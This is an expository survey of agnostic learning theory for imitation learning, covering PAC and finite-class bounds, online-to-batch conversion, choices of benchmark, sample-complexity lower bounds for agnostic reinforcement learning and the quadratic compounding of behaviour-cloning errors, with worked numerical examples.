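# Agnostic learning guarantees for policies and rewards learned from demonstrations

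## Agnostic learning and what changes when the data are demonstrations

In learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, an algorithm learns to act from records of another agent acting. The demonstrator may be a human driver, a hand-written controller or another trained model. Any guarantee for such an algorithm compares the learner with a benchmark. Much of the theory, according to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), assumes that the demonstrator's policy is in the learner's policy class, the set of policies it chooses from. This assumption often fails. A robot may lack the demonstrator's sensors, and a person may act differently on two occasions that look identical in the data. An agnostic guarantee doesn't need this assumption and ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in its class, however good or bad that policy is.

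Agnostic learning comes from the theory of classification, where the definition is clean and the proof of its guarantee is short. The proof carries over to demonstrations almost unchanged, but it then guarantees agreement with the demonstrator, which is usually a proxy for what the designer wants.

### Policies, rewards and value

Most of the theory models the task as a Markov decision process. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) uses a standard version in which each episode starts in a random state. At each of H steps, the learner takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose distribution depends only on the current state and action. H is the horizon, and the full record of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. A policy π maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode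 in which π chooses every action. In most of the relevant settings, a demonstration is a trajectory without the rewards.

Authors scale rewards differently, so the scales are worth checking before comparing two bounds. Li caps the total reward of an episode at 1, while Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, cap the reward of each step at 1, so that values run up to H. A value gap of 0.1 on Li's scale is therefore a gap of 0.1·H on theirs.

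With H = 1 the process becomes a contextual bandit. For example, a doctor sees a patient's history (the context), chooses a treatment and observes the outcome. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use this example to stress that the doctor never observes the outcomes of the treatments not given. In the simpler case of binary classification, the action is the predicted label and the reward is 1 if the prediction is right, so anyone who sees the true label knows the reward for both actions. Predicting well and acting well are the same by definition only in this special case, because value equals one minus the error rate.

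### PAC learning, realizable and agnostic

Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A learner receives n independent examples from an unknown distribution and returns a prediction rule, called a hypothesis. In the original setting, called realizable, some hypothesis in a known class labels every input correctly. The class is PAC learnable if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of examples is enough for the learner to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. That number may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the distribution.

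The agnostic setting drops the perfect hypothesis. Inputs and labels now come from an arbitrary joint distribution, so that two identical inputs may carry different labels. Writing L(h) for the expected loss of hypothesis h and ĥ for the learner's output, the requirement becomes

L(ĥ) ≤ min L(h) + ε,

where the minimum runs over the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, credit this formulation to Haussler in 1992; *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) credits Kearns, Schapire and Sellie alongside him. The difference L(ĥ) − min L(h) is the excess risk. The minimum itself is the best-in-class error, and more data cannot reduce it. If the best hypothesis errs on 30% of inputs, a learner that errs on 31% has an excess risk of 0.01 and has, by this standard, succeeded.

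Agnostic learning compares the learner with the best predictor in a class because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out competing with the best conceivable predictor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learning algorithm that sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule labels perfectly but on which the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A larger class lowers the best-in-class error but raises the number of examples needed to come close to it.

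### The finite-class bound

The agnostic guarantee can be written explicitly for a class of N hypotheses and a loss between 0 and 1. The algorithm is empirical risk minimization, which returns the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on the n examples.

Fix one hypothesis h. Its average loss on the sample is a mean of n independent terms, each with expectation L(h). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this mean misses L(h) by more than u, in either direction, by 2·exp(−2nu²). The probability that any of the N hypotheses misses by more than u is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, 2N·exp(−2nu²); this step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving gives

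u = √( log(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in the class has a sample loss within u of its true loss. The true loss of ĥ is then at most its sample loss plus u. Its sample loss is no larger than that of the best hypothesis, which in turn is at most the best-in-class error plus u. Adding up,

excess risk ≤ 2·√( log(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 40,000 is about 10.6, u is about 0.023, and the bound is about 0.046. If the best of the thousand hypotheses errs on 30% of inputs, the chosen one errs on at most 34.6%, with 95% confidence. A class of a million hypotheses would raise the bound only to 0.059, because N enters through its logarithm. Reducing the bound to 0.01 with the original thousand hypotheses would take about 212,000 examples, about 21 times as many.

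Infinite classes require another measure of size. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a crude one, the discretization trick, which counts the possible settings of d parameters stored in 64 bits each. For a policy with a million parameters and ε = 0.05, their formula requires about 51 billion examples. The guarantee still holds for smaller samples, but it is vacuous. The standard measure for binary classification is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

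The proof does not depend on where the labels came from, so it also applies to demonstrations, with the demonstrated action as the label. For the same reason, it does not show whether the demonstrated actions are good.

### Why the rate changes from 1/n to 1/√n

In the realizable setting, a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis. A hypothesis with error above ε is correct on all n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). Summing this bound over the class and solving for ε as before gives an error of at most log(N/δ)/n. With the numbers above, this is about 0.001, roughly 46 times smaller than the agnostic bound.

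Without realizability, every hypothesis makes mistakes, and the learner has to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 31% by counting mistakes on a sample. With n examples, an observed rate near 30% fluctuates by about √(0.3 × 0.7/n), so the learner cannot reliably detect differences smaller than the order of 1/√n, and halving the excess risk takes four times as much data.

The transition between the two regimes is gradual, and the exact form of it is recent. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner for classes of VC dimension d whose excess risk is at most a constant times

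√( B·(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

where B is the best-in-class error. A lower bound of the same form, which they trace to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Setting d + log(1/δ) to 10 and n to 10,000 and ignoring the constant, the expression equals 0.001 for B = 0, 0.002 for B = 0.001 and 0.011 for B = 0.1. The constant in the theorem is 2·10⁸, so the result fixes how the rate scales and is useless for computing a sample size. The learner is also "improper": the classifier it returns need not belong to the class.

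Learning from demonstrations will often have the slow rate. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions at random in every state, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Any deterministic policy disagrees with at least 30% of the demonstrated actions, so B is at least 0.3 for a class of such policies. The situation is different under log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrated action. Foster and Rakhlin count the problem as realizable under this loss if the class contains the demonstrator's action probabilities, however random these are. They also show that, even when the class does not contain those probabilities, an average of Bayesian mixtures over the class has an expected excess log loss of at most log(N)/n, about 0.0007 in the running example. This fast agnostic rate has two drawbacks. The output is again a mixture from outside the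 class, and the best-in-class log loss can be very large if every policy gives some demonstrated action a probability near zero.

### Online regret and its conversion to excess risk

Everything so far assumes independent examples from one distribution. Online learning drops that assumption too. Examples arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, and the learner commits to a predictor before seeing each one. Its regret after T rounds is its cumulative loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight.

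Empirical risk minimization can fail in this setting. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1", and labels that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. A learner that follows the hypothesis with the better record so far, and predicts 0 when the records tie, errs in every round, while each hypothesis errs in about half. The exponential weights algorithm addresses this by randomizing. It draws a hypothesis with probability proportional to exp(−η × its cumulative loss), for a suitable step size η. In the form that Li uses, its expected regret over T rounds with N hypotheses is at most √(T·log(N)/2), for any sequence of losses in an interval of length 1. For a thousand hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 186, or 0.019 per round.

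Online-to-batch conversion turns such a regret bound into an excess-risk bound when the examples are independent draws. The predictor of round t depends only on the earlier examples, so its expected loss on example t equals its expected true risk. The best hypothesis in hindsight has, on average, a loss no larger than the best-in-class error, because it is chosen to minimize loss on the observed examples. So a predictor picked uniformly at random from the T rounds has an expected excess risk of at most the average regret, here 0.019. Averaging the predictors also works if the loss is convex in the prediction. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) notes that the random pick needs no convexity, so it also covers the zero-one loss that counts disagreements. The class must still be limited, however. *Online-to-PAC Conversions*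 (2023) notes that low regret against every comparator is possible only where classical measures such as the VC dimension are finite.

Regret bounds matter for imitation because a learner that acts while it trains generates its own sequence of states, and those states are not independent draws from any distribution.

### What is different about demonstrations

A demonstrated action is a choice someone made for reasons the data may not contain, whereas a label in classification is the right answer, perhaps with noise. A learner with zero excess risk reproduces the demonstrator's choices, including errors and habits, as often as its class allows.

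Demonstrations do not record value, the quantity the designer cares about. This makes learning from them harder than learning from contextual bandit data, which include the outcomes of the actions taken. For example, a doctor who has assigned two treatments by coin flip can estimate the value of any fixed policy by summing the outcomes of the patients who received the treatment it prescribes, dividing by the number of all patients, and doubling the result, because only about half the patients received the prescribed treatment. Without the outcomes, the doctor cannot compute this estimate. Judah and colleagues tested their method on balancing a pole on a cart, with a reward of +1 for each step in which the pole stayed up and the cart stayed in bounds, and −1 otherwise. They used this reward to score the finished policies, but the learner never saw it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*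 addresses the missing reward by assuming that it belongs to a known class and asking for good performance under every reward in that class.

In classification, the learner's predictions do not affect which inputs arrive, but in a multi-step process its actions determine which states it meets next. A bound on disagreement over the demonstrator's states therefore implies little about disagreement elsewhere. Judah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bicycle that can fall and never recover. Asking the demonstrator about states drawn uniformly from the whole state space produced notably poor policies, because many of those states were falls that no action could prevent or undo. How errors accumulate over the horizon H needs a separate analysis. In Judah and colleagues' agnostic extension, even the best-in-class error is multiplied by a power of H.

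Sequential data also reduce the effective sample size, because steps within one trajectory depend on each other. 100 trajectories of 100 steps are therefore not 10,000 independent examples. The finite-class proof still works if we treat the average loss over each trajectory as a single observation, but then n is 100, and the bound for a thousand policies rises from 0.046 to 0.46.

### Three quantities under one name

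Authors use "regret" or "suboptimality" for at least three things besides online regret. Foster and Rakhlin use "regret" for excess prediction loss as well as online regret. Judah and colleagues use it for the value gap between the demonstrator and the learner, V(demonstrator) − V(learner). Li's objective bounds the value gap between the best policy in the class and the learner, max V(π) − V(learner).

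A one-step example shows how far prediction loss and reward can diverge. In a clinic, 80% of patients are routine and 20% are urgent. The demonstrator gives drug A to routine patients and drug B to urgent ones. The learner can choose only between two policies, "always A" and "always B". These disagree with the demonstrator on 20% and 80% of patients, so their excess prediction losses are 0 and 0.60. For routine patients, A earns a reward of 0.9 and B earns 0.8. For urgent patients, one drug earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the learner cannot tell which from the demonstrations.

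| Drug that works in urgent cases | Learner's policy | Excess prediction loss | Value gap to demonstrator | Value gap to best policy in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (demonstrator is right) | always A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B (demonstrator is right) | always B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 |
| A (demonstrator is wrong) | always A | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| A (demonstrator is wrong) | always B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

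The data are identical in both cases, so a learner that minimizes disagreement picks "always A" in both. That policy is the worse of the two if the demonstrator is right, but if the demonstrator is wrong, it is the better one and also beats the demonstrator. Unlimited demonstrations would not change the choice, because the excess prediction loss is already zero.

The two value gaps differ by a fixed amount, V(demonstrator) − max V(π), which is 0.08 in the first case and −0.20 in the second. No learner can influence it. This helps in reading bounds of the form

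V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ min [ V(demonstrator) − V(π) ] + ε,

which Li shows to be unattainable in general with a modest number of queries. The inequality looks like a promise about the demonstrator, but the demonstrator's value stands on both sides and cancels. What remains is V(learner) ≥ max V(π) − ε, a claim about the best policy in the class. In Li's lower bound the demonstrator is optimal but lies outside the class, and the learner may ask for the exact value of any action in any state under the demonstrator's policy. For some classes of N policies, with N as large as 2^H, a learner that is to achieve ε = 1/4 still needs a number of queries proportional to N, put either to the demonstrator or to a simulator of the environment. The number of examples in the finite-class bound grows only with log N.

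## Choosing the benchmark the learner is compared with

A guarantee for learning from demonstrations can compare the learner with the demonstrator, the optimal policy, the best policy in the policy class, or the best imitator in that class. The best policy in the class is the one with the highest value, and the best imitator is the one with the smallest prediction loss on the demonstrated actions. The optimal policy is at least as good as the other three, and the best policy in the class is at least as good as the best imitator. The demonstrator's rank can vary. In the clinic example, the demonstrator can do better or worse than the best policy in the class, depending on which drug works.

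| Benchmark | What the guarantee bounds | What the learner needs besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best imitator in the class | Excess prediction loss | A policy class of limited size |
| Demonstrator's value | V(demonstrator) − V(learner) | A known class that contains the demonstrator's policy or, in single-step problems, the true reward |
| Best value in the class | max V(π) − V(learner) | Observed rewards and, over many steps, further conditions |
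| Optimal value | V(optimal) − V(learner) | Either an optimal demonstrator, or observed rewards and a class that contains an optimal policy |

### What each comparison requires

Competing with the best imitator takes the least, because the finite-class bound already covers it for independent demonstrations, whatever the reward is.

To compete with the demonstrator's value, a learner needs an assumption about either the demonstrator or the reward. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two for single-step problems such as answering a question. One can assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class and leave the reward arbitrary, or assume that the reward belongs to a known class and leave the demonstrator arbitrary. For solutions to a maths problem, the policy assumption requires a model of how particular students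 write, while the reward assumption requires only a model of what makes a solution correct.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a known reward class is in general no longer enough when there are several steps. They show that a learner can succeed if it instead has a class containing the demonstrator's value function, which gives the expected total reward for taking a given action in a given state and letting the demonstrator act from then on. The learner must also be able to ask the demonstrator for actions in the states the learner reaches.

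Competing with the best value in the class requires data on rewards. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) studies the single-step version with contextual bandit data, which include the outcomes. The data also need overlap, meaning that every treatment had at least some minimum probability of being chosen in every context. If a doctor never gave drug B to patients over 80, the data contain nothing about how a policy that gives it to them would perform.

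A learned policy's gap to the optimal policy equals its gap to the best policy in the class plus V(optimal) − max V(π), where the maximum is over policies in the class. The second term depends only on the class. According to *Policy Learning with Abstention*, it is generally impossible to know in advance whether a class such as depth-three decision trees contains the optimal treatment policy. A learner with only demonstrations can still compete with the optimal policy if the demonstrator is optimal, because the demonstrator and the optimal policy are then the same benchmark.

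### A best imitator that earns nothing

Low prediction loss is the easiest guarantee to obtain, but the policy with the lowest loss in its class can still earn no reward. Suppose a problem has one state and three actions. The demonstrator plays a1 with probability 0.3, a2 with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.4. Actions a1 and a2 earn a reward of 1, and b earns 0. The class contains the three constant policies. A learner that minimizes zero-one loss chooses the policy that always plays b, which earns 0, while the demonstrator earns 0.6 on average.

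| Policy | Disagreement with demonstrator | Excess prediction loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |
| always a2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |
| always b | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| demonstrator's own mix (outside the class) | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

The best imitator is "always b". It has zero excess risk, but its value is 0, compared with 0.6 for the demonstrator and 1 for the best policy in the class. More data would only make the learner more likely to choose "always b". Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator, which draws its actions independently with the same probabilities, disagrees with the demonstrator more often than "always b" does.

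The demonstrator usually picks a good action but splits these choices between two equivalent actions, while its mistake is always the same action, b. The problem gets worse with more good actions. If nine of them share the remaining probability equally, b becomes the most frequent action once its probability exceeds 10%. A demonstrator who is right 89% of the time can therefore have a best imitator that is always wrong. This is realistic for written answers because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a maths question can have millions of valid solutions that differ only in how they are written.

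Adding randomized policies to the class does not help under zero-one loss, because the loss of a mixture is the average of the losses of its parts. Under log loss, the demonstrator's mix becomes the best imitator if the class contains it, and the learner then earns 0.6. If the class leaves the mix out, minimizing log loss can still select a poor policy. Suppose the class has three policies, and each plays its favourite action with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.05 each. The policy that favours b has the lowest expected log loss, 1.84 compared with 2.13 for the other two, but its value is only 0.1.

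### Identical demonstrations, opposite rewards

A second example shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy in the class from the same demonstrations. There is again one state, and the demonstrator plays a 60% of the time and b 40%. The reward is either 1 for a and 0 for b, or the reverse.

Let p be the probability that the learner ends up playing a, averaged over the demonstrations it might see and its own randomness. This probability is the same under both rewards because the demonstrations have the same distribution and the learner never observes a reward. The learner's gap to the best policy is 1 − p if a is the rewarded action and p if b is. These gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. This holds for every algorithm and any number of demonstrations.

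| Learner | Gap to best policy if a pays | Gap to best policy if b pays | Gap to demonstrator if a pays | Gap to demonstrator if b pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| copy of the 60/40 mix | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that copies the demonstrator's action probabilities has a worse worst case than a coin flip when the benchmark is the best policy, but it is the only learner that never does worse than the demonstrator. In a single state, a policy's value is the average reward of the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so two policies with the same probabilities have the same value under any reward. Joshi and colleagues prove an approximate version for many contexts. If the policy class contains the demonstrator, maximum likelihood brings the learner's action probabilities close to the demonstrator's. For any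 reward between 0 and 1, the gap in value is at most the remaining distance between those probabilities, which shrinks at a rate of order √(log N/n). When there are many steps and the policy class need not contain the demonstrator, the corresponding approach is a game in which the learner tries to match the demonstrator's value under all rewards in a class at once.

The impossibility depends on both rewards being compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour. If the designer knows that the demonstrator earns more than 0.5, only the reward for a remains, and "always a" is optimal. Any claim that a method can beat its demonstrator from demonstrations alone needs an assumption of this kind, which can be wrong. Assuming that the most frequent action is best would solve the 60/40 problem if a pays, but it leads to choosing b in the three-action problem, where the demonstrator also earns 0.6.

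### Demonstrators who make mistakes or disagree

Demonstrations alone support comparing the learner with the demonstrator's average performance, mistakes included. A demonstrator who acts differently in identical states needs no special treatment, because they are following a randomized policy, which has a value like any other policy.

The same goes for a pool of several people. Suppose person k contributes a share w_k of the trajectories and has value V_k. Drawing a trajectory from the pool is equivalent to picking person k with probability w_k and letting them act for the whole episode, so the pool's value is the weighted average of the V_k. For three equally represented people with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the benchmark is 0.6.

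The pool also corresponds to a single policy, which plays each action in each state and at each step as often as the pool plays it there. This policy visits every state-action pair as often as the pool does, so it has the same value. The equivalence fails if the learner's version of the state omits something relevant. Suppose there are two steps, and the reward is 1 if the two actions match. One person always plays left and the other always plays right, so both earn 1. A learner that copies the frequencies at each step without remembering its first action plays left or right with equal probability both times, and earns 0.5 on average.

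The identical-data argument applies to competing with the best person in the pool, at 0.9 instead of 0.6. The 60/40 data could come from one person who always plays a and another who always plays b. Attaching names to the records would separate the two but would not show which of them is right. Some methods therefore collect more information, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) lists confidence scores, rankings of demonstrations and preference feedback among the usual kinds. Others assume that most demonstrations are good. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested RIL, a rival method that assumes most demonstrations are optimal, on data in which at least half the demonstrations came from an early, suboptimal checkpoint of a trained policy. RIL became less reliable at telling good demonstrations from bad ones.

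The demonstrator's value can also be too high a benchmark. *RAIL* (2026) describes robot training in which a teacher policy uses variables that the student cannot observe or recover. No student policy can then reproduce the teacher's decisions exactly, and a gap in value may remain no matter how much data the student receives.

A learner may not improve by moving only part of the way towards a better demonstrator. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by a clever method that the student cannot carry out, while the student's own slower method works half the time. If the student adopts only the teacher's first step, it will do worse. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a general version of this for a student that shifts its choice of next action slightly towards the teacher's preferences and then completes the task itself. The shift raises the student's expected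 reward only if the teacher tends to prefer actions from which the student can do well.

### The cost of best-in-class value over many steps

A learner that observes rewards avoids the obstacle in the 60/40 example, because it can try both actions and soon find out which one gives more reward. In single-step problems, this also works for large policy classes, because the learner can use one set of random trials, like the doctor's coin-flip assignments, to evaluate every policy at once.

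Over H steps with A actions each, the number of episodes the same method needs grows exponentially with H. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the method under its usual name, importance sampling. The learner chooses every action uniformly at random. To estimate the value of a policy, it adds up the total rewards of the episodes in which every action agrees with that policy, multiplies by A^H and divides by the total number of episodes. With two actions and 20 steps, only about one episode in a million agrees with any given deterministic policy. For a class of N policies, the method needs on the order of A^H·log(N)/ε² episodes.

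There are two obvious alternatives. The learner can run each policy separately, which takes about N/ε² episodes, or it can learn how the environment behaves in every state, which takes about H·|states|·A/ε². Jia and colleagues set these upper bounds against a lower bound that they credit to Krishnamurthy and coauthors in 2016. For some policy class, any algorithm needs a number of samples of order

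min( A^H, N, |states|·A ) / ε²

to come within ε of the best policy in the class. So in the worst case, up to logarithms and a factor of H, nothing improves on the cheapest of the three methods. This is true even with a generative model, a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any state and action the learner names.

With two actions, 20 steps, about a million policies, a very large state space and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 100 million. For a class of the same size, the finite-class bound for classification guarantees the same accuracy with about 3,500 labelled examples. Classification needs fewer because each label gives information about every hypothesis, whereas an episode gives information only about the policies that would have acted the same way.

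A combination lock shows where the exponential comes from. A hidden sequence of 20 binary actions earns a reward of 1, any deviation earns 0, and the class contains all 2^20 fixed sequences, so each failed episode eliminates only one sequence. If states repeat, the learner can still open the lock fairly quickly by trying each action in each state. The hard versions prevent this by replacing each hidden state with an observation drawn at random from an exponentially large set, so the learner almost never sees the same observation twice.

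The lower bound holds only for some policy classes. Jia and colleagues describe a class in which each policy plays action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. For this class, the learner needs on the order of H³·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. Each policy plays action 1 at most once per episode, so it is enough to try "play 1 at step h and 0 otherwise" for each h.

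They measure this difference by the spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at any one step of any deterministic environment. It is at most A with one step and can grow to A^H with H steps. With a generative model, the number of samples needed is proportional to the spanning capacity, up to factors of log N and powers of H. A learner that can only run episodes from the start may need far more. Querying a demonstrator outside the class does not remove this dependence, since Li's lower bound on the number of queries also grows at least linearly with the spanning capacity.

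These results are about the number of samples needed, but computation can be an obstacle too. According to *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025), finding a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard even if the value functions of all policies in the class are linear in given features.

### Conditions under which it becomes feasible

Better access to the environment helps only in certain combinations. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) first let the learner start episodes from a distribution that covers the states well. For some classes of 2^H policies, the learner still needs a number of samples exponential in H to come within 1/16 of the best policy, at least if its algorithm is deterministic and returns a member of the class. The construction adds decoy states to the lock,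 and their final rewards are the opposite of those for the good states. Any fixed sequence of actions played from such a random start gives a reward of 1 half the time, so the rewards carry no information about the right sequence.

Letting the learner return to states it has already seen is not enough by itself either. The two kinds of access together are enough in Block MDPs, environments with a limited number of hidden states in which every observation belongs to exactly one hidden state. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step to build a small model in which every policy in the class has nearly its true value, then returns the policy that does best in that model. The number of samples is polynomial in A, H, 1/ε, log N, the number of hidden states and a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the largest ratio of the probability of reaching a state in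 a single transition to that state's probability under the starting distribution. The guarantee is agnostic because the policy class may be arbitrary.

Realizability can substitute for the ability to return to earlier states, but it helps less. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) assumes that the class contains an optimal policy and that the learner can start from a well-covering distribution. With the same coverage coefficient C, the number of samples then grows like (A·C)^(2√H), and no algorithm of the type considered can avoid an exponential in √H. For 100 steps and A = C = 2, this factor is about 10^12, compared with about 10^30 for A^H. Under a weaker coverage condition, the number of samples is again exponential in H. These results deserve more caution than the earlier ones because the note only sketches its lower-bound proofs and Li reports obtaining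 the results with the language model GPT 5.6 Pro.

Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, put a condition on the relation between the class and the environment instead. For every policy π in the class, they require

max V(π′) − V(π) ≤ ν·G(π) + ε₀,

where G(π) is the largest gain, to first order, from moving π towards another member of the class. A policy that no small move can improve is then within ε₀ of the best. The condition, called variational gradient dominance, does not require an optimal policy in the class. The combination lock violates it for any useful ε₀: if a fixed sequence is wrong in two places, correcting either one gains nothing, although the policy is 1 below the best.

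Under this condition, an older algorithm called conservative policy iteration reaches a gap of at most

8(2ν² + 1)·H³/K + 2νε + ε₀

after K rounds. Here H is an effective horizon for tasks that discount later rewards, and ε is the error made in each round. With ν = 1 and H = 10, where values run up to 10, the first term falls to 1 after 24,000 rounds. The algorithm has to store a policy from every round, which is impractical for large neural networks. Sherman and colleagues also analyse three algorithms that store at most two policies, but these need a convex class, one that contains every mixture of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form such a class.

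They estimated ν while training on two simple control tasks and two small video games, with ten runs each. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. They compared each policy with the best value reached in the same run. This was the global optimum on the control tasks, but training could end in a local optimum in the games, so the experiments do not show how large ε₀ is in the games.

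## Counting departures from the demonstrated action

Behaviour cloning with zero-one loss competes with whichever policy in the class departs least often from the demonstrated actions. Even a policy that rarely departs can lose most of the demonstrator's value over many steps, because one departure can spoil the rest of the episode. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a bound on the lost value that grows with the square of the horizon.

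### From disagreement to lost value

Let the reward of each step lie between 0 and 1, so that values run up to H. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's in a state that the demonstrator visits, averaged over the H steps. The learner's policy is deterministic, while the demonstrator may randomize. Then

V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ H²·ε.

To prove this, we split the demonstrator's trajectories into those with a departure and those without. The probabilities of a departure at each of the H steps add up to Hε, so by the union bound at most a fraction Hε of the trajectories contain one. A trajectory without a departure is at least as likely under the learner as under the demonstrator, because the learner plays those actions with certainty and the environment responds in the same way. The learner therefore earns at least as much from these trajectories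 as the demonstrator. The demonstrator earns at most H on each of the others, so the learner's total shortfall is at most H × Hε.

If a wrong action affected only the reward of its own step, the loss would be at most Hε. The second factor of H covers the worst case, where the policy loses every reward after its first departure.

In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire prove a looser bound of 2√ε·H² for demonstrators who randomize. The argument above gives H²·ε for these demonstrators too, since only the learner has to be deterministic. The H²·ε bound holds with equality in the earlier three-action example, where H = 1 and "always b" disagrees with the demonstrator 60% of the time and earns 0.6 less.

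### An example that attains the bound

Suppose a machine earns 1 at each of 50 steps if someone presses its start button at the first step. Otherwise it locks and earns nothing. Pressing the button later has no effect. The demonstrator presses at the first step and waits for the other 49. The learner cannot tell the first step from the others, and its policy class contains only "always wait" and "always press".

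| Policy | Disagreement with demonstrator | Excess prediction loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always wait | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| always press | 0.98 | 0.96 | 50 |
| demonstrator (outside the class) | 0 | −0.02 | 50 |

Behaviour cloning chooses "always wait", which agrees with the demonstrator 98% of the time and earns no reward. The gap of 50 equals the bound, 50² × 0.02. The gap can also equal the bound at smaller error rates. If the machine needs starting in only a tenth of the episodes and is already running in the rest, "always wait" has an error of 0.002 and a gap of 5 = 50² × 0.002.

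Ross and Bagnell's own example has the same form. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that the learner's expected cost in this example is (1 − Hε) times the demonstrator's cost plus H²·ε, as if the learner incurred the maximum cost with probability Hε. The paper also cites an example by Kääriäinen in which errors can cancel. His formula corresponds to a binary sequence in which a wrong prediction flips all later predictions until another error flips them back. With ε = 0.02 and 50 steps, the expected number of mistakes is about 14.6, compared with one for a predictor that always sees the correct previous symbol.

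These examples show that the step from error rate to value cannot be improved in general, but not that learning is hard. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single demonstration is enough to learn a perfect policy in Ross and Bagnell's example. In the start-button example, no number of demonstrations is enough, because the class is too limited.

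Quadratic growth can also come from missing data. Rajaraman and colleagues describe an earlier result for learners that don't know the environment's dynamics. In the worst case, such a learner has a probability of order |states|/n at each step of meeting a state that none of the n demonstrations covered. If it cannot recover from a wrong guess, its chance of being off course by step t is about t·|states|/n, and summing over H steps gives a loss of order |states|·H²/n. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so no algorithm does fundamentally better than cloning in the worst case. A learner that knows the dynamics can plan its way back, which reduces H² to H^1.5. The worst case also allows the demonstrator's choices at different steps to be unrelated. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*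 (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with log loss avoids the quadratic growth for deterministic demonstrators if the policy class contains the demonstrator and uses the same parameters at all steps.

### Zero excess risk is not enough

Without realizability, ε includes the best-in-class error, and the bound becomes

V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ H²·(best-in-class error + excess risk).

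With H = 50 and a best-in-class error of 0.02, the bound is 50 even if the excess risk is zero. No value gap can be larger than 50, so the guarantee gives no information. Reducing the bound to 5, a tenth of the maximum possible gap, would require a best-in-class error of at most 0.002.

In general, the bound is vacuous once the best-in-class error reaches 1/H, which is one expected departure per trajectory. Rescaling the rewards does not help. For a total reward of at most R, Foster and colleagues give a bound of R·H·ε, up to a constant, which also reaches the maximum total reward, R, at ε = 1/H.

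Making the excess risk small also takes many trajectories. Suppose the best-in-class error is zero but the learner relies on the agnostic finite-class bound, with a thousand policies and 95% confidence. To bring H²·(excess risk) down to 5, it needs an excess risk of 0.002 and hence about 5.3 million trajectories, if each trajectory counts as one observation. Syed and Schapire instead train a separate classifier for each step. The examples for each classifier are then independent because they come from different trajectories, but each trajectory still provides only one example per classifier.

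The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Syed and Schapire describe an optimal demonstrator who picks one of two actions at random in every state. Both actions must be optimal, so a learner that always plays one of them is also optimal, yet it disagrees with the demonstrator half the time. With H = 50, the bound on its value gap is 1,250, while the true gap is zero.

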